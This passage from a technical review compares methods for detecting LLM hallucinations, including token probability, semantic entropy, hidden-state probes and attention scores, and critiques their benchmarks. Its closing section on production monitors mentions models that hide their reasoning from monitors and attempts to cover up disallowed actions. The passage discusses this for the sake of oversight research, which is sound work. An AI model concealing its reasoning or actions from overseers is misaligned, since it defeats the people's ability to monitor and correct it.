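Such a guarantee covers only the average over questions like those in the calibration set. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to keep errors below 10 percent on ARC-Challenge. The average error rate was 5 to 7 percent, but when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47 percent of trials. The failure persisted when they used the other model's scores to measure difficulty. In a test without such a shift, separate thresholds for each difficulty group, with a fallback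 to the general one, produced no violations in 500 trials for two of their three models. However, the separate thresholds reduced the share of questions answered from 85 to 48 percent for Qwen3-4B, from 70 to 48 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 29 to 8 percent for Gemma-3-4B.

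## Which wrong answers look certain, and which right answers look doubtful?

A threshold on a risk score can remove only errors that look risky. An error can look safe because the model learned something false and repeats it, but models also make confident errors on questions they normally answer correctly.

### Errors on facts the model can recall

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such errors in two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They put each question to a model six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing an answer only if all six replies matched the reference exactly. They then asked these questions again after a short, irrelevant preamble. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, which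 contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test and Bob has to answer.

They measured the certainty of each new answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\}\big)$$

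The threshold for certainty was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are rarer in the natural mix, which lowers the threshold and makes more of them count as certain. Even with the stricter threshold, 10 to 40 percent of errors counted as certain. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the child preamble, about 20 percent of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was no better than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

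Any imperfect signal leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are distinct from other errors. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both preambles. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with token probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap was 27 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. The weakest result was 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for random sets, for the same model on Natural Questions with semantic entropy. Confident errors are therefore not purely random, but they may still have the same causes as hesitant ones, because a question that gets a high-probability answer after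 one preamble will probably get one after another.

The student preamble has the further weakness of making a wrong answer from Bob a plausible continuation of the story, because it describes Alice as the smarter of the two and states that most students get at most three of the four questions right. Confident errors also appeared with the child preamble, which contains no such hint. *HACK* (2025) found that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on errors of this kind.

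A model can also recall two facts when asked about each separately, yet fail to use them when it has to choose between two answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, adds a fact that rules out one of them, and asks the model to choose between the two names. Two separate questions test whether the model can supply the relevant fact about each person. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist on 699 questions (23.9 percent). In 60.66 percent of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly.

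Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76 percent of all items, so if knowing the facts made no difference, about 76 percent of its errors would have been on those items. Its error rate was 19 percent when it knew both facts, about half the 40 percent rate when it lacked at least one. Across eight model settings, the share of errors made despite knowing both facts ranged from 36 to 80 percent. The highest share was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made few errors and knew both facts for nearly 98 percent of the items. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings made no errors.

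Hu and colleagues blame the errors on strong learned associations between a person and an attribute. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that models pick the more famous name. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of the questions, but every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest.

The study did not measure how certain Claude was, but it tested several detectors on answers from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528 and SelfCheckGPT 0.580, while three detectors that read hidden states scored between 0.569 and 0.657. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.987, so a system that has the evidence can find the errors easily.

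### When the supplied text is false or contradicts itself

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, so a model's answer often depends on a text of unknown quality. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a false but plausible passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. They sampled 15 answers per question from each model in each condition. With the false passage, nearly all of the sampled answers were wrong.

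For uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues treat the size of the logits as an amount of evidence. With $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as the $K$ highest logits at a position, they compute

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)}$$

They then selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with the false passage. With the false passage, the uncertainty scores bunched more tightly at low values, most of all for Gemma3-12B, whereas a useful signal would have shown more uncertainty on the wrong answers.

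This measure can fall while the model's probabilities stay the same. Logits of 20 and 18 give an $EU$ of 2/40, or 0.05, and logits of 30 and 28 give 2/60, or 0.033, but the softmax gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases. The reported scores also average only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer. The experiment therefore shows that the most certain parts of an answer do not become less certain when a passage misleads the model. It does not directly show that token probability fails to the same degree, although the near-uniform wrong answers suggest that sampling would not help much.

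The prompt also told the models to answer only from the supplied sources, so a model that repeated the false passage was following its instructions. Low uncertainty is reasonable as a measure of what the passage says, but it is misleading if a user takes it as a sign that the answer is true.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, would grade the same behavior the opposite way. They call an answer an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text. If a passage says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, they count the answer as an error, even though 1998 is correct. They call false answers from memory extrinsic hallucinations, including invented details about things that do not exist.

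They tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on both kinds of error. Semantic entropy did best on errors from memory. When the model lacks a fact, little constrains the details it supplies, so they vary between samples. Semantic entropy did poorly on errors against a source. It and EigenScore, the measure behind INSIDE, both had an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, where the right response is to point out the conflict. Every sample draws on the same passage, so the samples can agree on an answer the passage does not support.

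The attention-based method RAUQ reached 0.709 on those passages, and the best variant by Hajji and colleagues 0.722. RAUQ passes confidence from each token to the next:

$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is an attention weight. In the original, $a_t$ is the attention to the previous token. The best variant instead averages attention over all the input tokens, on the idea that a model is more likely to fabricate when it attends little to the passage.

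The formula gives little support to that explanation. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over a 300-token prompt is at most 1/300, no matter how closely the model attends to the passage. The second term is then almost zero, which leaves the token probability times a constant. Yet perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, scored just 0.504 on the same data. The variant's advantage must come mostly from something else, possibly the first token, which has no predecessor and counts for more in short answers. Hajji and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ on the benchmarks they report. The evidence that semantic entropy fails on contradictory passages is therefore stronger than the evidence that attention succeeds.

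### Wrong tool calls

When a language model works as an agent, it acts by writing tool calls, such as an instruction to transfer 500 dollars to account 1234. Another program usually executes the call before anyone reads it. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to detect wrong calls in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A call counted as wrong if it failed an automatic check against a reference call.

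Their abstract says that token probability and agreement among five samples reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 across the seven models. Their detailed results cover five models and are less uniform. These are the scores when low confidence counts as a sign of error:

| Model | Token log-probability | Agreement of five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.505 |
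| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.672 | 0.180 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.346 | 0.500 |

Only the first three models fit the stated range. Gemma's score of 0.180 is far below chance, meaning that in 82 percent of comparisons between a wrong call and a right one, the samples agreed more on the wrong one. Phi-4 tended to give its wrong calls higher probability than its right ones. Noël and colleagues report these two scores with the direction reversed, as 0.820 and 0.655, but a user would need labeled examples to know which models' confidence to reverse. The scoring procedure for Gemma and Phi-4 also differed from the one used for the other three models.

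The rigid format of a tool call may be one reason that token probability does so badly. Suppose a call has 40 tokens, of which 38 are brackets, quotation marks and other predictable text with a probability of 0.99 each, and the other two are the account number, with a probability of only 0.5 each. The average probability per token (the geometric mean) is still 0.96, which hides the doubt about the account number. Averaging can't explain why five samples agree on the same wrong account, though.

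The most important errors here are probably calls to real tools with wrong arguments, since some newer models rarely call tools that do not exist. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta found no calls to nonexistent tools among 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. The highest rate among Qwen3 models was 1.87 percent.

### Right answers that look doubtful

A correct answer can look uncertain because there are many ways to word it. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers with the same meaning, but Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a poor grouping splits one belief into several and inflates the uncertainty. If all ten samples give the right answer, but three use a phrase that the grouping model does not recognize as equivalent, the clusters have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 nats instead of zero. *Semantic Token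 Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for wording without repeated sampling. It adds up the probabilities of next tokens with similar meanings, so synonyms no longer count as separate answers.

Grouping answers by meaning cannot stop right answers from looking doubtful when a question has several valid answers that differ in meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models nearly always settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, so ambiguity seldom causes this kind of false alarm.

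Scores for single tokens have a different difficulty, because the most informative words in a text are also the hardest to predict. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, examined 157 short biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided them into 18,785 entities, meaning units such as a date or a place name, of which 15 percent were false. Llama3-8B then read the biographies, and five methods turned its outputs into an uncertainty score for each entity:

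| Score | AUROC | Share of flagged entities that were false | Share of false entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

In a text with 100 entities, 15 of them false, token entropy would flag about 76, 13 false and 63 true. CCP, which compares a token only with alternatives that agree with it or contradict it, flagged every entity.

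The excess of flags is partly due to the threshold, which Yeh and colleagues chose because it gave the highest F1 score. If 15 percent of entities are false, flagging every entity gives an F1 of 0.26, and a signal barely better than chance cannot score much higher. The AUROC of 0.57 does not depend on a threshold, so it is stronger evidence that token scores work badly here.

However, ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while the probabilities came from Llama and 16 other models. The scores therefore measure how improbable ChatGPT's text was under another model. A true but obscure birthplace may look doubtful only because the smaller model never learned it. The study is a fair test of checking one model's text with another, but it provides less evidence about how well the token probabilities of the model that wrote the text would work.

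The two better methods take context into account, but both still make errors. SAR gives a word less weight if the sentence keeps nearly the same meaning without it. Removing "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz changes little by that test, so SAR tends to miss false place names. Focus scores only keywords and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them. This helps near the ends of sentences, where 36 percent of entities were false, compared with 9 percent in the first six words. But it also raises the uncertainty scores of true statements that follow a doubtful one.

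### Do the signals measure anything besides self-consistency?

Chen and colleagues offer a general explanation for confident errors. They argue that the mainstream methods are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups by similarity without any information about which group is right. Semantic entropy does this openly. Another family of methods does it through a network of sampled answers. These methods score the similarity of every pair, collect the scores in a matrix $W$, and compute

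$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

where $D$ holds each answer's total similarity to the whole set and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. Suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise. Each distinct meaning then contributes one eigenvalue of 0, all the other eigenvalues are 1, and $U$ is simply the number of distinct meanings. Ten samples that agree on a wrong date get a score of 1, the lowest possible, and so do ten that agree on the right one.

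The argument is weaker for P(True), the probability with which a model endorses its own answer. Chen and colleagues show that the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B fall into separate regions when P(True) is high and when it is low. But the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so we would expect some separation whether or not the score tracks truth. Their results also suggest that the methods measure different things. On a set of science questions, they compared the tenth that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the tenth that P(True) rated most uncertain. The Jaccard similarity was 0.080, compared with about 0.053 for two random tenths. They present this as evidence that the scores are unreliable, but it also undermines their claim that the methods are "philosophically identical".

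These methods miss confident errors whether or not they use clustering, because nothing in their calculations depends on whether the answer is true. Token entropy, which Chen and colleagues place outside their framework, involves no clustering, yet it is also low for a confident error. The methods can still be useful, because consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, and semantic entropy did far better than chance on average in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

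Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases inflate such averages. They propose a harder test, which counts how many errors a signal catches when it may raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of right answers. Semantic entropy would catch none of the errors on which all samples agree, because they get the same score as unanimous right answers. They also consider the objection that uncertainty is supposed to describe a model's belief, so a model with a firm false belief should report high confidence. They accept that such a measure is useful for research, but reject it as a safeguard.

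The argument does not cover probes trained on correctness labels, which Chen and colleagues recommend. The labels add information about the truth, but a probe learns whatever pattern in the hidden states best predicts them. If the model was uncertain about most of the wrong answers in the probe's training data, that pattern may be little more than uncertainty.

The labels help much more on some tasks than on others. They help a lot on tool calls, where the hidden-state probe that Noël and colleagues tested scored between 0.848 and 0.969 on the seven models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers also detect types of tool-call error that were missing from their training data. For confident errors on known facts, the published version of the study by Simhi and colleagues reports that a probe-based method did better than existing ones. Scores were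 lower on the scientist questions, where the best hidden-state detector scored 0.657 on all the questions and 0.730 on those for which Llama had both facts.

A probe also learns the mistakes in its training labels. For open-ended answers, researchers often let another model decide what is correct, or accept any answer whose wording overlaps enough with a reference. If this grading marks a good paraphrase as wrong, the probe learns to flag it. Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking of detection methods also changes with the cutoff for counting an answer as correct.

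## How well do detectors built on internal states hold up under stricter tests?

Even when its training labels are correct, a probe can learn a pattern that has nothing to do with truth. Researchers usually test a probe on examples held back from training, which reveals whether it memorized its training examples but not whether it relies on a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. If most of the wrong answers are long, for instance, a probe that measures length will pass the test and then fail on data where length does not predict whether an answer is wrong.

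### Shortcuts through task type and length

RAGTruth is a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported content marked by human annotators. It mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured records (in a format called JSON) into prose. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that this mixture alone can produce a good score. Their test results for LLaMA-2 7B imply the following counts:

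| Task | Answers | With hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Records to prose | 150 | 123 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 |
| Summarizing | 150 | 51 |

Suppose a detector ignores the answer and flags everything from the first task. It flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54 percent) and 27 of the other 224 (12 percent). For a detector with only two possible outputs, the AUROC depends on these two rates:

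$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} \approx 0.71$$

Dubanowska and colleagues tried this rule and got the same figure. SAPLMA, the probe Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, scored 0.70, and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.71. The leading method, ReDeEP, combines attention to the document with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks change the model's prediction. Its two versions scored 0.73 and 0.75. When each task was scored separately, the version that had scored 0.73 fell to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on records.

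Detectors could use task type as a shortcut because it is easy to read from the hidden states. A linear probe on the last layer identified the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0. Reliance on this shortcut would explain why the published detectors' scores fall when the task is held constant, though the probe result doesn't prove that they rely on it. Some signal remains within tasks, since a plain logistic regression reached an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69 on each.

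Length is a harder shortcut to rule out because it can enter through the signal itself. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measures how far each attention head is from spreading its attention evenly over the $T$ tokens it can see:

$$D = \ln T - H(P)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the head's attention weights. The method averages $D$ over the answer to get one number per head, and a logistic regression predicts correctness from these numbers. Tests on three models with three to seven billion parameters gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

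A head that puts all its attention on one token has an entropy of zero, so its divergence in a text of $T$ tokens is $\ln T$. That is 3.9 nats for 50 tokens and 4.6 nats for 100, although the head behaves identically in both. The probe can therefore detect text length from the attention numbers. Length also helps predict correctness on TriviaQA, where longer answers tended to be wrong. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, which becomes 0.64 when shorter answers are scored as more likely to be correct.

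Length alone cannot explain a score of 0.84, and attention seems to carry a real signal on these datasets. However, van Dijk scored length and attention separately, so the results don't show how much attention would add once length is known. Also, no head was selected for the probe on all four datasets, and none was shared by all three models.

### Answers that the model did not write

Many tests give the model a finished answer and record its hidden states as it processes the text. This procedure, called teacher forcing, lets the researcher control exactly what is wrong with each answer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) used it in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* to find out which faults three unsupervised measures respond to.

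Two of the measures start from a matrix $H$ with one hidden state per row. They use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $HH^\top$, which describe how widely the $m$ token vectors spread in different directions. The hidden score and the matrix entropy are

$$HS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln \lambda_i, \qquad ME = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The third, the attention score, is the average logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself.

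The answers followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Yeats and colleagues then introduced faults one at a time. They changed the number, added a word such as "maybe", paired the answer with another question, repeated the sentence with conflicting numbers, or cut it short. They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting words. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with all the questions pooled:

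| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged wording | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting repetitions | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The measures respond strongly to the form of a text and only weakly to a false number. For example, repeated sentences have similar hidden states, which push some eigenvalues toward zero and lower the hidden score. As a result, contradictory answers that repeat sentences are rated as especially safe. Even these figures somewhat overstate the measures' performance, because each comes from the best-performing layer.

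The measures detected false numbers better within a single subject than when subjects were pooled. Within subjects, the hidden score reached 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on dates, but only 0.53 on counting. Pooling lowers the result because scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose right and wrong answers score 10 and 12 in mathematics, and 20 and 22 in history. The wrong answer scores higher within each subject, but a right answer in history looks riskier than a wrong one in mathematics.

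To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues changed the number in each answer by 1, 2 and 5 in both directions and recomputed the measure $f$ for all six versions. They then expressed the original score relative to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the others:

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This raised the pooled AUROC to 0.96 for the hidden score and the matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score, even for the smallest numerical errors.

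The correction probably would not work as well on a model's own errors. Yeats and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish text it wrote from text it was given, so its hidden states are a reasonable substitute for those of a natural hallucination. The model does perform the same calculation in both cases, but the errors are different. A model that can work out the right number will usually assign a low probability to one that a researcher altered. When a model writes 2437 by itself, it does so because 2437 was likely, so there is less reason to expect that number to stand out from its neighbors.

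### What PARALLAX found

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that supplied answers account for much of the field's reported progress. They tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B using six datasets. They also tested a few of the methods on eleven other models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using two of those datasets.

In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one. The paper describes the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live generation, in which a model responds freely and someone labels the response afterwards.

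To find out how far wording alone could explain a good score, they compared the false answer $r_{\text{false}}$ with the reference answer $r_{\text{ref}}$:

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{false}}),\, \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The tf-idf function turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more. This baseline uses no hidden states or probabilities, yet it reached 0.98 on HaluEval. A selection of the main results on Llama-3.3-70B follows:

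| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

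DRIFT is their own supervised probe. It averages the answer's hidden states at each of four depths in the upper part of the network and fits a logistic regression to the differences between these averages. Bhatnagar and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated method.

The most informative result comes from a second run on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. *HaluEval* (2023) reports that an automatic two-step process produced 30,000 false answers for the benchmark. A probe can learn to recognize the style of such answers, but this doesn't help when the model writes both the right and the wrong answers.

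The text-similarity baseline's score of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline needs the reference answer, which a user does not have. The formula also gives one number for each pair of texts, so it cannot rank a right answer against a wrong one without another step. If that step compares each answer with the reference, the right answer matches itself and scores highest almost by definition. The baseline therefore shows that the prompt contained enough information to identify the right answer, but not that any particular detector used it. SAPLMA was near chance on HaluEval even though the model had the same text in its prompt.

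### Do the figures in PARALLAX agree?

PARALLAX reports in its text that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The 0.78 comes from a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that score is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe.

The paper reports the text-similarity baseline's score on HaluBench as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. Its statement that DRIFT's 0.915 exceeds the baseline by 0.144 supports the higher figure. So wording is informative on HaluBench too, though the two leading probes still do clearly better.

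DRIFT reports different scores for the same task in different tables. On HaluEval, its probe scores 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer results, where it was both trained and tested on HaluEval. Unless the transfer table used a different version of the data, the 0.64 casts doubt on the drop to 0.62, because the probe would have scored about the same with the answers supplied. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, the scores in those tables are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40.

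The decoding setting may have lowered the scores of methods that depend on sampling. The appendix specifies greedy decoding for all text generation, which would make ten samples of one answer identical. INSIDE measures how much samples vary, so it would then score exactly 0.5, as it does on four of the six datasets. Other results seem to require samples that differ, so greedy decoding may not have been used everywhere. Still, these low scores are poor evidence against sampling methods. Semantic entropy did much better when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on answers that the models had written themselves.

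Describing HaluBench as live generation is also misleading. Each of its roughly 15,000 entries contains a passage, a question, an answer and a PASS or FAIL label, according to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024). *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes how Lynx, a judge model from the company that released HaluBench, checks such answers against the document. HaluBench appeared in July 2024, and most of the twelve tested models, including Llama-3.3-70B, came out later, so the published labels cannot apply to answers that those models wrote.

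Llama-3.3-70B, the model under test, only read the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth, though other models may have written them freely. RAGTruth's human labels also predate Llama-3.3-70B. A score of 0.91 on HaluBench shows that a probe can use a model's hidden states to check whether a passage supports an answer the model didn't write, but not that those states reveal the model's own errors. Scores near chance on RAGTruth also don't show that hidden states fail to reveal the model's own errors.

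Two further results suggest that the HaluBench score depends on some simple property of the texts. The best single method did about as well after training on 20 examples as it did after training on the full set. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini scored 0.900 with DRIFT, almost as high as Llama-3.3-70B, which stores much more factual knowledge. We would expect a larger difference if the probe relied on that knowledge. HaluBench also draws on several subject areas, so it needs the same check for task type that Dubanowska and colleagues applied to RAGTruth.

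PARALLAX's warning about supplied answers remains sound, and one small test on a model's own answers supports it. Its ranking of the 22 methods is much less secure.

### Do probes work on questions they were not trained on?

The strictest common test is to train a detector on one dataset and evaluate it on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. With LLaMA-2 7B, none did much better than chance:

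| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD, after training on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |

ReDeEP does not train a probe, but researchers tune its settings on a dataset, and these did not transfer either. On Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, its AUROC for LLaMA-3 8B was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

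Transfer between the three tasks within RAGTruth was also poor, with most scores between 0.45 and 0.60. This may be partly because Dubanowska and colleagues mostly used the layer that had done best on the full mixture of tasks, where a detector can use task type as a shortcut. Another layer might have transferred better. They recommend comparing every new detector with a naive rule and a simple linear probe, and testing it on a different dataset.

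Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *DRIFT*. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the hidden states of one middle layer, either for the question alone or for the question and answer. Each model answered factual questions from memory, and GPT-4o labeled the answers by comparing them with references. The researchers then trained the detector on one of four datasets and tested it on the others, always using layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

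Most of the transfer scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same four datasets. A transferred detector that reads only the question therefore performs about as well as semantic entropy and needs much less computation.

This success is narrower than the term "hallucination detector" suggests. A detector that reads only the question gives every possible answer the same score, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to fail on that question. It may have learned which questions are hard in general, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged about their similar predictor. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that their method detects a lack of knowledge, but not errors learned from false training data or errors of reasoning. It may also miss errors driven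 by strong associations. Their study did not control for output confidence, so some of the signal may already be present in the token probabilities.

They report that abstaining on the fifth of TriviaQA questions with the lowest confidence raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.7 to 91.6 percent, but elsewhere they give its accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7 percent. The reported gain from abstaining needs caution because it depends on this accuracy figure, though the AUROCs do not.

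Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, also had models write their own answers. Their detector, Gnosis, uses about 5 million parameters to compress the last-layer hidden states of the whole prompt and response, and the attention maps from every layer, and predict whether the final answer is correct. They trained one detector per model on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. On new competition problems, it scored 0.95 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.79 for the entropy of the token probabilities.

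They also tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions that played no part in training. In this table, each pair gives the AUROC of token entropy and then that of Gnosis:

| Model | TriviaQA (in training) | MMLU-Pro (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.68 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
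| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.75 |

Gnosis beat token entropy in every comparison. For the three Qwen models, however, its advantage on unfamiliar questions was between a quarter and two fifths of its advantage on trivia. This suggests that Gnosis learned both a general signal and something specific to its training data. For gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, its advantage was larger on unfamiliar questions than on trivia.

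A reader trained on Qwen3-1.7B also worked on larger models of the same family. It scored 0.93 on the 4B Thinking model's mathematics answers, compared with 0.96 for a reader trained on that model. Transfer was weaker between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The tests left out responses without a valid final answer, so they provide little evidence about how well the readers work when a model runs out of space or never reaches an answer.

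### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from who wrote the answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues, Ghasemabadi and Niu, and van Dijk all tested models on answers they had generated themselves, whereas PARALLAX mostly used answers from elsewhere. A hidden state that reflects a model's doubt about its own answer may be uninformative about an answer it didn't write.

In the tests by Dubanowska and colleagues, the RAGTruth answers came from the same LLaMA-2 model whose hidden states the detectors used, so the detectors did not fail because a different model wrote the answers. They more likely failed because RAGTruth contains a different kind of error. When a model answers from memory, a wrong answer often means that it lacks a fact, and this can look similar in trivia, web searches and academic questions. In RAGTruth, a wrong answer departs from a supplied document. A model can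 misread a table or add a detail to a summary without lacking any fact, and the two kinds of error may leave different traces in the hidden states.

How well a detector transfers also depends on how similar the datasets are. Three of the four datasets that Bhatnagar and colleagues used consist of short factual questions. The fourth, MMLU-Pro, is multiple choice, and a detector can transfer between the two formats if it has learned something about gaps in the model's knowledge. SQuAD and RAGTruth both supply a source text, but the RAGTruth training data also includes summaries and descriptions of records.

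The studies also differ in the amount of training data. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 31,000 labeled answers from Qwen on TriviaQA alone, while PARALLAX trained on 400 examples from RAGTruth. No study has varied the kind of error while keeping the detector and the amount of data fixed. Training Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector on RAGTruth, one task at a time, would be a direct test.

The attention results cannot resolve this disagreement because van Dijk trained and tested each detector on data from the same dataset. The selected heads differed between datasets, which makes easy transfer less likely. However, removing the most influential heads barely changed the score, so several sets of heads may carry the same information.

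### Internal monitors in production

AI developers have begun to use internal signals despite these problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has had some success in translating its models' internal activity into readable text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

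The main reason for the work is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey is concerned with misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, such as an attempt to cover up a disallowed action. A monitor for such behavior can be useful even if it misses an invented date, so its use in production is not evidence that monitors can reliably detect factual errors from hidden states.

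## Do hidden states register truth, or only that something is being recalled?

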